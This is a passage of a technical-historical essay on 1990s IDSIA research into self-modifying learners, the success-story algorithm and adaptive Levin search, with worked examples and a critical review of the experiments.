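# Learning to improve one's own learning: the success-story algorithm and incremental self-improvement at IDSIA in the 1990s

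## From self-referential learning to incremental self-improvement, 1987–1995

An ordinary machine-learning program gets better at its task by following a fixed learning rule that people wrote. A program that learns chess, for example, may adjust a million numbers after each game, but it always uses the same formula to adjust them. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering, at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA in Lugano, built small programs that could change how they learned. A fixed rule, the success-story algorithm, undid every change that was not followed by a higher rate of reward.

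A student learning French vocabulary can illustrate the basic terms. The student's *policy* is whatever determines the next action, such as which card to turn over or when to reread or stop. *Reward* is the number of words right in the weekly test. Before opening the book, the student already tends to expect a French word that looks English to mean what it does in English. A tendency like this, present before any data arrive, is an *inductive bias*. In the programs described here, the bias consists of the probabilities that the learner gives to candidate programs, so changing the policy also changes the bias. If the student notices that self-testing works better than rereading and switches to it, every later word takes less time to learn. Learning that improves the learning method itself in this way is called *metalearning*, or learning to learn.

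*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) defined learning to learn more strictly. A learner qualifies only if it measures how early learning affects later learning and has an explicit method for using those measurements to improve its strategies. A student who discovers self-testing by accident and happens to stick with it would not qualify.

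The work began in Munich, where Schmidhuber was born in 1963 and took his diploma and doctorate at the Technical University of Munich. He became a director of IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research, in 1995. Wiering came to Lugano from the University of Amsterdam to do doctoral research under him, and stayed from 1995 to 1999, according to Wiering's *Curriculum Vitae*. Wiering's obituary from TU Delft lists his main interest as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward alone. Zhao worked on versions with several learners in one environment, the subject of a 1996 paper by Zhao and Schmidhuber, *Incremental Self-Improvement for Life-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The Swiss National Science Foundation supported the 1997 paper with a grant titled "incremental self-improvement".

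### Evolution applied to itself

In 1986, for an advanced lab course in Munich, Schmidhuber, Dickmanns and Winklhofer used a genetic algorithm to evolve Prolog programs. A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidates, drops the poor ones and makes new ones from the rest, either by random edits (mutation) or by splicing two candidates together (crossover). Both operations are crude because neither depends on what a program does. Schmidhuber wanted better operations, and the obvious way to get them was to evolve them as well.

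Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), turned this into a general proposal. He argued that no small set of algorithms captures learning, and that a system needs many strategies for many contexts and so should learn the strategies too. It should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the means of solving it. In his first scheme, *meta-evolution*, a second pool of programs modifies the programs in the first pool and earns reward according to how well the modified programs perform. A third pool modifies the second, and the hierarchy can grow without limit.

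Hand-written mutation and crossover still run the top level, however many levels there are, and a program several levels up earns its reward only through a long chain of intermediaries. Schmidhuber came to find the explicit levels unnatural, so the thesis also contained a second scheme, "prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms", which merges the levels into one. The system works in a language that can inspect and rewrite all of the system's relevant parts, including those that do the rewriting, and pressure to earn reward is supposed to organise the result.

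Schmidhuber implemented a simple language of this kind and ran it, but he conceded in the abstract that the results were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference", and that his computers were too weak to make such cases likely within a reasonable time. Seven years later he added the more basic criticism that the thesis had no convincing way to assign credit. A learner that changes itself a thousand times and then does well must work out which changes helped. If it can't, harmful changes survive alongside good ones, and there is no reason to expect the system to improve.

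Schmidhuber has since made large claims for the thesis. Schmidhuber (2017) labelled it "First concrete RSI" in a list of references on his slides. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself in ways that also make it better at further improvement. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, described the thesis's second scheme as a first kind of metalearning from reward. These claims are at least arguable as claims about a design, but it is clear from the abstract that the thesis did not contain a working self-improver.

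The thesis drew on EURISKO, a program that the American researcher Douglas Lenat had described a few years earlier, in 1983, and that appears to have already been learning to learn. EURISKO represented heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, as pieces of Lisp code. It could therefore generate, modify and test heuristics much as it did other concepts, and Lenat reported that it had discovered heuristics for discovering heuristics.

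Schmidhuber objected that all such systems either left essential parts of themselves unmodifiable or lacked a convincing method of credit assignment, or both. Schmidhuber and colleagues later wrote more specifically that the approach of Lenat, EURISKO's author, needed a person to step in from time to time and define which concepts were interesting. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise write that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand. Schmidhuber co-authored that survey, so it is not independent support. The objection still has force, because when a person decides which changes survive, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement to credit to the program.

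### A network that rewrites its own weights

Schmidhuber next tried the idea on neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers attached to its connections, and an algorithm outside the network normally sets them. In his 1993 conference paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, which built on a 1992 technical report, he gave the network the means to set its own weights.

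Every connection receives a binary address. One group of output units spells out the address of a connection to read, and the weight of that connection appears at a special input one step later. A second group spells out the address of a connection to change, and a further output, Δ, sets the size of the change. Because the addresses are binary, each group needs only about ten units for a thousand connections. Other inputs show the network its own errors. The rule for a change is

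w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²),

where w is the weight of a connection, adr(w) its address and mod(t) the pattern on the second group of outputs at time t. The function g equals 1 when the two match and drops to nearly 0 when they do not, so the change lands on one connection and leaves the others almost alone. Nothing exempts the connections that produce the addresses and the changes. In principle the network can alter the way it alters itself.

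The network still needs initial training by gradient descent. Because all the functions involved are smooth, one can calculate how a slight change in each initial weight would affect the total error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. This procedure adjusts only the weights with which the network begins a training sequence; the network makes its own changes during the sequence. With n connections, each time step takes on the order of n² log n operations, or roughly ten million for a thousand connections. The error surface also has unusually many local minima, points where every small change increases the error even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Schmidhuber called the paper a thought experiment and reported no tests.

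By 1994 he was dissatisfied with this design too, because of the local minima and because gradient descent needs repeatable training sequences. A learner in the world seldom meets the same situation twice. Judging the network by its performance on fixed sequences also leaves out how changes made early in a self-modifying learner's history affect everything that comes later, which is most of what matters to such a learner.

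### The 1994 report

The method that Schmidhuber called *incremental self-improvement* dates from November 1994. It appeared in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994), a Munich technical report that he revised in January 1995, and it gave up both gradients and repeatable training. He had spent part of that autumn on a simpler idea that later developed into adaptive Levin search: find a program that solves a problem, then raise the probabilities of its instructions before searching again. At first glance the results looked better than those he went on to publish, but he had no principled way to decide how to adjust the probabilities, a decision the new method left to the learner.

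The learner is a small simulated computer whose memory is a row of numbered cells. *Work cells* hold ordinary numbers, among them inputs from the environment. *Program cells* generate the learner's actions, and each has a table with a probability for every instruction in the language. At the start all entries are equal. A pointer marks the current program cell, and the computer repeats a short cycle:

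1. It draws an instruction at random according to the table of the current cell.
2. It draws the instruction's arguments, up to three numbers, from the tables of the cells that follow.
3. It checks that the result is valid and, if so, carries it out.
4. It moves the pointer on, unless the instruction was a jump to another cell. An invalid instruction sends the pointer back to the first program cell.

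Thirteen of the general instructions are common in simple machine languages, such as add, subtract, copy, compare-and-jump, and stop. Schmidhuber added instructions that act on the probability tables. GetP copies a probability into a work cell, where the learner can use it like any other number. IncP raises a probability and DecP lowers one.

IncP takes a whole number c between 1 and 99, replaces the chosen probability P by 1 − (c/100)(1 − P), and multiplies every other entry in the same table by c/100. With 19 instructions, each starts at 1/19, or about 5%. A single IncP with c = 50 raises one of them to about 53% and halves the others, so one action can turn a near-random choice in a cell into a strong bias toward one instruction. The computer ignores any change that would push an entry below 0.1%, so every instruction remains possible and the learner never stops exploring altogether.

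IncP and DecP are themselves entries in these tables, so a learner that executes IncP may make IncP more or less likely in some cell, or direct it towards different targets. The design therefore does not need the levels of the 1987 thesis, because the policy changes itself, and changes how it changes itself, through actions it selects with some probability. Schmidhuber stressed that the language is universal, meaning that, given enough memory, it can express any algorithm and hence any learning algorithm. Universality guarantees only that such programs exist in the space the learner searches, and the report does not estimate how likely the learner is to find one.

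The report bases credit assignment on elapsed time. The learner has one life, from time zero to a last step that it need not know in advance, and nobody divides that life into trials or resets the memory. The learner tries to collect as much total reward as possible by the end. A procedure that it cannot modify restores the old probabilities if reward has not come faster after a completed self-modification. Time spent on learning counts in full. Each draw from a probability table takes one time step, and so does saving or restoring a table. Similarly, the hours the student spends comparing study methods would count against words learned per hour.

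### Two experiments

Schmidhuber tested the design on two small tasks, running each with and without self-modification. He wrote that the studies were meant to illustrate how the system works, and he did not attempt statistics or comparisons with other learning methods.

The first task involves 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29 and all initially zero. Every 1,000 time steps, the learner receives one point for each variable that contains its own number, and then all the variables return to zero. Variable 0 therefore starts out correct. To earn more points, the learner has to discover that only one of its 19 instructions, Write, changes the variables, and that writing earns a point only when the value matches the variable's number. Each version ran for a billion steps, with a million reward events, and took about half a day on a Sun workstation.

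Without self-modification, the learner averaged 1.41 points per event, about one of which was the free point, and it did not improve with age. With self-modification, its average had reached 10.5 after 10,000 events. It first got a perfect score after 286,918 events. At the end of its life, its average was about 23.7 out of a possible 30 and still rising. Its average over its whole life was 18.7. The learner made 36,729 changes to its probabilities in the first million steps. When the run ended, 185 changes from 132 separate self-modifications remained in force.

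Schmidhuber switched self-modification off by making IncP and DecP do nothing. No other instruction can change a probability, so the system in that condition drew its instructions from the same uniform tables for a billion steps and could not learn. The gap between 1.41 and 23.7 is therefore a gap between a learner and a non-learner, and it cannot show that changing one's learning rule beats a good rule that stays fixed. Showing that would require a control that learns by a conventional method, or one in which IncP and DecP work on every instruction except those that modify the policy.

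The same caveat applies to the second task, a maze adapted from the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. The learner moves one field at a time across a grid of 9 by 6 fields with seven obstacles, from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When it reaches the goal, it receives 100 points and is returned to the start. Its inputs indicate whether each neighbouring field is blocked and whether it has reached the goal, but not where it is. The maze is therefore a *partially observable environment*, meaning that the current input does not reveal the full situation.

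Without self-modification the average trip took 12,637 time steps. With it, the average was down to 79.7 by the end of a billion steps and still falling, and the fastest single trip took 22. The shortest possible route has 14 moves, each of which costs at least one step. (The total reward printed for the run without self-modification is about ten times what trips of 12,637 steps would yield, so the trip lengths are the better guide.)

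Schmidhuber also ran the maze experiment with corrupted inputs. Progress was much slower at first, but the record was 20 steps shortly after the billionth step and 18 when that life ended at 1.5 billion. This was slightly better than the record with good inputs. With only one life in each condition, the difference may be chance, but the result also suggests that the inputs mattered little. The start and goal never move, and a fixed sequence of 14 moves would solve the maze without any inputs.

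Schmidhuber was most interested in the unevenness of the progress. In the maze with good inputs, the record stayed at 83 steps for more than five million time steps, longer than the learner had been running until then. It then fell six times in about 2.4 million time steps, to 32. He read such bursts as a "revolutionary" shift of bias that opened the way to a series of smaller improvements, and compared them to the history of science. He may be right, but the shape of the curve does not settle whether the learning method had improved, because a learner with a fixed rule can also stop improving until a lucky discovery makes further gains possible.

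The surviving changes are more direct evidence. At one point in the writing task, 167 of them were in force. Five had altered the probability of IncP in one particular program cell, and eight had altered the probability of the instruction that ends a self-modification. The learner was therefore changing how it modified itself, and those changes had survived the fixed procedure's checks. Schmidhuber did not rerun the task without them, so it is unknown whether they made later learning any faster. The self-modifications were also very simple, averaging fewer than 1.5 surviving changes each at the end of that run, although the language could in principle express elaborate learning algorithms.

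He did not expect the method to win on problems like these. For many toy tasks, he wrote, a user can build enough knowledge into a conventional algorithm to beat a learner that begins with uniform probabilities and searches for learning strategies as well as solutions. He expected the advantage to come in the long run, from regularities the programmer had not foreseen. Both of his tasks stayed the same throughout, so neither could test whether a learning strategy acquired on one problem helps with the next.

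## The success-story algorithm, 1996–1997

Some changes are useful only because of the later changes they make possible. Suppose the student of French spends two weeks learning the phonetic alphabet. The weekly tests don't cover it, so the student's marks drop at first. Afterwards, the student can read the pronunciation of any new word from the dictionary, and so learns faster. The two weeks would look wasted if they were judged only by the next test.

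Each learner at IDSIA had only one life and made every change once, in circumstances that might not recur. It therefore couldn't compare results with and without a change, as a school could by teaching the alphabet to only half of its students and comparing the two halves at the end of the year. *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (1999) states that there is "only one single training example" of a change's long-term usefulness, which is the average reward per unit of time since the learner made the change. That average includes all reward earned after later changes, so an early change gets credit for preparing them.

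The average reward since the change means little without an earlier average to compare it with, and it is not obvious how far back that earlier average should reach. Schmidhuber and colleagues ask how many trials should count if a life consists of many trials with chance outcomes. Their algorithm takes the starting points from the learner's own history. They called it environment-independent reinforcement acceleration (EIRA) in papers of 1996 and the *success-story algorithm* (SSA) by 1997.

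### The basic cycle

The algorithm keeps its records on a stack, a pile from which it can remove only the top item. The stack holds old pieces of the policy and, between them, *checkpoints*. A checkpoint is a pair of numbers: a time, and the total reward received up to that time. The learner starts with an empty stack and repeats four steps:

1. It acts according to its policy until an evaluation is due or until it selects an action that will change the policy.
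2. If an evaluation is due, the algorithm compares the average reward since the newest checkpoint with the average since the checkpoint below it, or since the start of life if there is none below. If the newer average is higher, the algorithm adds a checkpoint for the present moment and the evaluation ends. Otherwise it restores all the old values stored above the newest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and compares again. If no checkpoint is left, it simply adds one.
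3. If the selected action will change the policy, the learner first copies the parts about to change onto the stack, and then carries out the action.
4. It returns to the first step, unless its life is over.

The algorithm evaluates every kind of change in the same way. One action might raise a single probability, and another might run a neural-network training procedure or a lengthy statistical analysis. The algorithm counts the time each action takes, so a slow method has to produce enough extra reward to make up for it.

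The algorithm restores only the saved parts of the policy to their old values. The learner's memory and surroundings stay as they are. In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber acknowledged that not all indirect effects of a change can be undone, though the learner may develop strategies for reversing some of them. The programmer decides what to save. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, a re-implementation from 2019, adds a neural network to the learner. One version saves changes to the network on the stack, while another does not save the changes made by the network's ordinary training, so the algorithm cannot undo them.

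The 1994 method was a special case of this cycle. It ran its check after every instruction, except while a self-modification was in progress, and the changes came from the learner's own probability-changing instructions. In the 1997 version, evaluations can happen at any time, the programmer or the policy can determine when, and the changes can come from any learning algorithm. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997), for example, an evaluation happens whenever the learner is about to begin a new self-modification.

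### The criterion and a worked example

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, t_V be the times of the surviving checkpoints, from oldest to newest. At the end of an evaluation, just before the algorithm adds the new checkpoint, they satisfy the *success-story criterion*:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V).

In words, average reward since each surviving checkpoint is higher than since every earlier one, and higher than since the start of life.

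Suppose a learner makes no changes before time 100. Evaluations occur at times 100, 200, 300 and 400, when its total reward is 10, 30, 45 and 50. For simplicity, undoing a change takes no time.

| Time | Average since newest checkpoint | Average since the one below, or since the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none yet | none yet | Add first checkpoint |
| 200 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 30/200 = 0.15 | Keep changes made since 100; add checkpoint |
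| 300 | 15/100 = 0.15 | 35/200 = 0.175 | Undo changes made since 200; compare again |
| 300 | 35/200 = 0.175 | 45/300 = 0.15 | Keep changes made between 100 and 200; add checkpoint |
| 400 | 5/100 = 0.05 | 40/300 = 0.133 | Undo changes made since 300; compare again |
| 400 | 40/300 = 0.133 | 50/400 = 0.125 | Keep changes made between 100 and 200; add checkpoint |

Between times 300 and 400 the learner earned 5 points, half of what it had earned in its first 100 steps with no changes. The changes made between 100 and 200 still survive, because the average reward since time 100 includes the higher reward earned before time 300. If the learner keeps earning 5 points per 100 steps, the changes survive again at time 500, when the average since time 100 is 0.1125 points per step and the average since the start is 0.11. At time 600 both averages are exactly 0.10, and the algorithm undoes the changes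 because the more recent average must be higher for them to survive.

The criterion requires average reward to be higher in each stretch between surviving checkpoints than in the stretch before. This is because the average since an older checkpoint is a weighted mean of the averages before and after the newer one, so the average since the newer checkpoint can exceed that mean only if it exceeds the average of the stretch before it. In the example, the four stretches of 100 steps average 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The rise from 0.10 to 0.20 meets the criterion, but the fall to 0.15 does not. Undoing the changes that failed merges their stretch with the one before it, and the combined average of 0.175 is still higher than 0.10.

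The algorithm can stop at the first comparison that succeeds because every stretch except the latest is over and its average is fixed. If those averages were in rising order at the last evaluation, they still are. The algorithm reviews an old change only after it has undone every change above it on the stack. In the 1994 experiments, Schmidhuber found that the top-level procedure hardly ever undid anything older than the ten most recent surviving self-modifications. That may mean the old changes were good, but later successes also kept them from being tested again.

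### What the algorithm guarantees

The surviving changes meet the criterion at the end of every evaluation, whatever the environment is like. The proof does not require the *Markov assumption*, which is that the learner's current observation contains everything from the past that matters for the future. This assumption holds in noughts and crosses, where the board shows everything a player needs to know, but fails in poker, where earlier bets carry information that a player's cards do not. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The proof that its estimates become correct relies on the Markov assumption and on unlimited experience.

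The guarantee is easy to give because the algorithm has just edited the record to fit it. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that an empty stack satisfies the criterion, as does a learner that never changes anything. They also say that in general environments no method is guaranteed to find the best policy or to keep raising reward in every interval of fixed length, and that they cannot reasonably say how fast the learner will improve. *Goedel Machines*, which compares the method with a later design, notes that the method does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes.

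Their positive claim is that if some available changes lead to lasting increases in reward, and no instruction's probability ever falls to zero, the learner will keep making and undoing changes until it finds some that last. In this sense, they write, "it cannot help getting better". But finding such changes could take far longer than a lifetime. Between evaluations, the learner also assumes that the changes that have survived so far will remain useful.

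### Reward that changes for other reasons

The algorithm compares reward before and after a change, and reward may rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the change. Suppose that total reward at time t is t², whatever the learner does. The average since a checkpoint at time s is then

(t² − s²)/(t − s) = t + s,

which is higher for later checkpoints. Every change survives. Now suppose that total reward is √t. The average since time s is

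(√t − √s)/(t − s) = 1/(√t + √s),

which is lower for later checkpoints, so every change fails its first evaluation. In neither case does any change make the slightest difference to reward. Similarly, if the French tests became easier every week, every new study habit would look like a success, and if they became harder quickly enough, the student would give up self-testing along with everything else.

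Luck can have the same effect as a trend. Suppose reward is random, with a fixed mean that the policy cannot influence, and the learner was unlucky before its first checkpoint. Its average reward after the checkpoint will settle near the mean, above that poor start, so a useless change made just after the checkpoint may survive for the rest of the learner's life. This can happen even though, as Schmidhuber and colleagues correctly write, the criterion offers no way to justify permanent changes in random environments.

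Schmidhuber had recognized the general problem in 1994. The learner, he wrote, will never have a proof that a given self-modification caused its higher reward. A "god-like" observer with more knowledge might judge a surviving change to be harmful, but the learner has only its own experience. He did not think such mistakes would be fatal, because a harmful change that survives will typically do so because later, useful changes have more than made up for it, and the learner can always reverse it with a further change. This answer is reasonable where the learner's own actions account for most of the variation in its reward, but it does not help in the t² case, where the environment, rather than later self-modifications, makes up for the harm and the learner gets no signal that anything needs reversing.

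The 1997 paper excludes the opposite case from the method's scope. Schmidhuber and colleagues write that the algorithm makes little sense in "unfriendly" environments, where reward constantly decreases no matter what the learner does. Any learner needs some such restriction. Schmidhuber argued in his paper on computable universes that most possible futures have nothing to do with the past, so learning is possible only where the world is regular. But this restriction excludes only environments in which good changes cannot survive. It allows environments where reward keeps increasing no matter what the learner does, and there the algorithm keeps every change.

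The same difficulty arises in a more ordinary case, when the task changes. In the 1994 report Schmidhuber argued that the algorithm would then undo its earlier modifications, newest first, until those left were useful for both tasks, and that it would undo all of them only if none was useful for the new task. I don't think this follows from the rule, as an example shows.

For example, a learner's original policy might get a reward of 0.10 per step on a first task and 0.01 on a second, and changes to the policy might raise these to 0.20 and 0.05. During the second task, the average reward since the changes falls towards 0.05. When it reaches 0.10, the average from before the changes, the algorithm undoes the changes, even though they had increased reward on the second task fivefold. If the learner then rediscovered them, it could not keep them until its lifetime average had dropped below 0.05.

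In cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a small re-implementation in which a learner faces four maze tasks in turn, reward dropped at the start of each new task, which caused the strict rule to empty the stack. The programmers therefore exempted every change from evaluation for its first 200 steps.

Schmidhuber's defence was that a learner without prior knowledge has no alternative, because it cannot tell a change in the world from a delayed effect of its own actions. A partial alternative is to switch back and forth between the old policy and the new, so that a steady trend affects both about equally. But short stretches would hide the slow effects of early changes on later ones, which the algorithm is supposed to measure.

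### Letting the learner choose when to be evaluated

In incremental self-improvement, the learner partly controls when its evaluations happen. The first policy change after an evaluation opens a self-modification, and an instruction called EndSelfMod closes it. In the 1994 version, evaluations resume as soon as the learner executes EndSelfMod. In the 1997 version, EndSelfMod also takes a number, and the learner can make no further policy changes until it has received that many more non-zero rewards. The evaluation then takes place.

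Schmidhuber gave two reasons for this arrangement. First, reward may come late. Under the 1994 rule, a self-modification that ended before any new reward arrived would have an average of zero, and the next check would undo it if the learner had earned anything earlier. Second, two changes may help together although each does harm alone. For instance, a jump to another part of the program may be useless until a second change has put something useful there.

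Time spent waiting counts against the learner, because its average is measured from the checkpoint and includes the wait. Suppose a learner has averaged 0.10 per step up to its first checkpoint, makes some changes and then earns nothing for 100 steps. Even if it earns 0.20 per step from then on, it needs more than 100 further steps to bring its average since the checkpoint above 0.10. It also cannot postpone the evaluation forever. With the 0.1% floor on probabilities in the 1994 experiments, the learner would execute EndSelfMod within about 1,000 instructions on average, even if it had reduced that instruction's probability to the minimum.

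The 1997 version has a weaker safeguard because it counts rewards instead of time. A change that almost eliminated reward would also delay its own evaluation, and the learner could not modify its policy until random actions earned the missing rewards.

In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) wrote that the method automatically learns to extend evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The design makes this possible, but the early experiments offer little evidence that it happens. The surviving changes to EndSelfMod in the 1994 writing task show that the learner adjusted its timing, but not that its evaluations became more reliable. In the 1997 function-learning experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the wait at five non-zero rewards, so the learner decided only when each self-modification should end.

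## Experiments with Levin search and self-modifying programs, 1996–1998

The success-story algorithm only selects which policy changes to keep, so something else has to propose them. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried two different sources. First they used a powerful search procedure, with a hand-written rule that adjusts the policy after every success. Then they returned to the 1994 approach, in which the learner changes its own policy with simple instructions.

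### Levin search

Someone who has lost their keys might spend ten minutes on their coat and bag and one minute on the car. If that fails, they might double both times and start again. *Levin search*, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, looks for programs in much the same way. It needs a set of basic instructions and a probability for each. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions. The search goes through phases numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and does the following in each:

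1. It picks out every program whose probability is at least 1 divided by the phase number.
2. It runs each of these programs until the program stops or uses up its time. The time limit is the program's probability times the phase number, divided by a constant c.
3. If a program solves the problem, the search ends. Otherwise the phase number doubles.

In the experiments at IDSIA, c was 0.005. A program with a probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore first ran in phase 1,024, for up to 205 steps, and could run for up to 410 steps in phase 2,048. These limits also keep programs that loop forever from holding up the others for long.

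Levin search gives a program with probability p roughly a fraction p of the total time. If the program needs t steps to solve the problem, the search finds it after about t/p steps in total. In theory, for a broad class of problems, the search time therefore grows no faster with problem size than the running time of any program that solves them. However, the factor 1/p grows quickly with the length of the solution. With nine equally likely instructions, each additional instruction makes the search about nine times longer. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the constant factor hidden in the theoretical result may be large.

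### A large maze with a simple solution

In *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996) used Levin search on partially observable mazes larger than those in most earlier work. POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision problems, are the standard mathematical model of partially observable environments. The 1997 paper describes a maze of 39 by 38 fields, 952 of them free, with one start and one goal. The agent can check only whether the field in front is blocked and whether the fields to its left and right are free.

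Eight of the nine instructions make the agent walk forward until it is blocked or a field beside it is free. Six of these also make it turn left or right afterwards. For example, one makes the agent walk forward until the field on its left is free and then turn left. The ninth, Jump, sends the program back to another instruction a chosen number of times. A program ends when the agent hits a wall, and the agent returns to the start of the maze for the next program.

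After 97,395,311 steps, Levin search found a program of four instructions that follows a shortest path of 127 steps. The program makes the agent walk to the fifth opening on the left and turn left, and repeats this six times. Its probability was about 1 in 3.8 million, so it first became eligible to run in phase 4,194,304.

Schmidhuber and colleagues compared Levin search with random search and with three versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The first version solved the maze in an average of 694,933 steps over ten simulations, about 140 times faster than Levin search, but its task was much easier because it could distinguish all 952 fields. The second version received only information about which of the four neighbouring fields were blocked, and the third received only the last five instructions it had executed. Neither of these two versions, nor random search,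 solved the maze within a billion steps in any of five simulations.

The comparison favours program search in two ways. The route through the maze is long but very regular, so a short program with two loops can describe it. The instructions also suit the maze, since they include walking to the next opening and turning there. Without Jump, the same route takes about 30 instructions in a row, and the chance of drawing them all correctly from the other eight is about 1 in 10²⁷. Random search and Q-learning did not have Jump. There was a good reason to withhold it from random search, which had no time limits to stop endless loops, but the result partly measures the value of being able to loop.

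Although two simple versions of Q-learning failed, an extension of Q-learning could also solve partially observable mazes with more states than most earlier work had attempted. Wiering and Schmidhuber (1997) described this extension in *HQ-LEARNING*. It divides a task into a sequence of subtasks, each simple enough to solve without memory.

### Learning from earlier solutions

Levin search starts every problem from the same probabilities, so it gains nothing from experience. Wiering and Schmidhuber therefore introduced *adaptive Levin search* (ALS). The policy in ALS is a table that contains, for each position in a program, the probability of each instruction. After every success, ALS moves the instruction that the successful program used at each position closer to certainty:

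P ← P + γ(1 − P) for the instruction used,
P ← (1 − γ)P for every other instruction at that position,

where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

If a program has four instructions, each with an initial probability of 1/9, and γ is 0.2, one success raises each probability to about 29% and the chance of drawing all four from 1 in 6,561 to about 1 in 144. But a program with a different instruction at each position becomes less than half as likely as before. After ten successes with the first program, the second would be about 7,500 times less likely than at the start, and Levin search would take correspondingly longer to find it. Schmidhuber and colleagues called ALS a heuristic and noted that its changes are not proven to speed up later searches. They therefore added the success-story algorithm, which can undo those changes.

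They tested the combination in a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals, numbered in order of distance from the start. The learner first had to find goals 1 to 4, in order, in each of ten epochs. Goal 5 was added for the next ten epochs, then goal 6, then goal 7. Each time the learner found a goal, it received a reward of 1 divided by the length of the path, and the probabilities were then changed. Whenever a goal was added, the probabilities were reset to their initial values in one condition and kept in the other.

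The table shows how many thousand steps each method needed in the first epoch with each set of goals, and in all 40 epochs together.

| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 | All epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 | – |
| ALS, reset | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 | 1,670 |
| SSA with ALS, reset | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 | 1,050 |
| ALS, carried over | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 | 1,820 |
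| SSA with ALS, carried over | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 | 873 |

Most of the gain over plain Levin search came from ALS. In the first epoch with all seven goals, ALS with learning carried over was 96 times faster than Levin search, and adding SSA made it another 26% faster. With learning carried over, SSA's speed-up in the first epochs was 13%, 41%, 126% and 26% for the four sets. The paper's text gives the range as 13% to 26%, but its own figures for the second and third sets are higher. With resets, SSA's speed-up ranged from 6% to 67%.

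The totals are better evidence for SSA. Carrying learning over raised the total from 1,670,000 steps to 1,820,000 without SSA, but reduced it from 1,050,000 to 873,000 with SSA.

The learning rates help to explain the difference. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried every rate from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and reported each method's results at its best rate. For ALS alone with learning carried over, the best rate was 0.05, and high rates made many goals unreachable. At 0.05 the learner was slow to benefit from repetition, and it spent about 840,000 steps on the 36 epochs in which no goal was new. SSA allowed a rate of 0.2, and the same epochs took about 200,000 steps.

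Goal 5 illustrates what SSA was correcting. The simplest program for reaching it was:

1. Walk until blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump back to instruction 1, eleven times.
3. Walk until blocked, then turn right.
4. Walk until blocked, then turn right.

The best program for goal 6 was the same except for its last instruction, which jumped back to instruction 3 three times. After learning goal 5, however, the learner strongly preferred walking and turning instructions at position 4. This is *overfitting*, in which a learner adapts so closely to one task that it does worse on the next. As the search for goal 6 went on without enough new reward, SSA undid some recent changes. This made the jump instruction more likely again, and the learner found goal 6 sooner.

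At the end of the run with learning carried over, 63 changes were in force with SSA, about 6% of the 996 in force with ALS alone. With resets, 61 changes were in force with SSA, about 16% of the 377 with ALS alone.

The experiment is reasonably good evidence that SSA can limit the harm from a crude learning rule's excessive changes. The size of the gain is less certain, because Schmidhuber and colleagues tuned the learning rates on the same tasks they reported results on, and didn't report how much results varied between runs. They also added a little random noise to the learning rate for SSA, which helped slightly, but not for ALS alone, where it made results worse. SSA with ALS solved every task at every learning rate they tried, which may be the more useful finding because a learner facing new tasks can't tune its learning rate on them in advance.

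Carrying learning over could also slow the learner down. In the last epoch with each set of goals, when the learner had practised the same goals nine times, SSA needed 6,230 steps in total with resets and 9,920 without. Schmidhuber and colleagues attributed the difference to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions.

Whether old learning is worth keeping depends on how much the tasks have in common. In a small re-implementation by cybertronai, the four goals lay in different corners of a 5-by-5 maze, so habits from one task misled the learner in the next. Over ten runs, SSA raised the average share of attempts that reached the goal from 70% to 83%, but a learner that started afresh on each task reached it every time.

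ALS changes which programs the search tries first, but it makes these changes using a fixed, hand-written rule. In his 2020 retrospective, Schmidhuber warned against confusing metalearning with simple transfer from one training set to another. By that standard, the maze experiments test transfer, and the evidence for metalearning has to come from the learners that modified themselves.

### A self-modifying learner and five functions

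The self-modifying learner of 1997 was a simpler version of the one from 1994. It had seven instructions: add, subtract, multiply, copy, return to the first program cell, raise a probability (IncProb) and end a self-modification (EndSelfMod). Its task was to compute functions of random numbers x, y and z, which appeared in three of its work cells. It received a reward of 1 when the number in a fourth cell was within 0.0001 of the correct answer. There were five functions, in order of difficulty:

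x + y,  x + y − z,  (x + y − z)²,  (x + y − z)⁴,  (x + y − z)⁸.

The learner began with the first function. Whenever the learner's reward had recently accelerated by more than a set threshold, the next function replaced the current one in another 1% of trials. When the replacement was complete, the process began again with the function after that.

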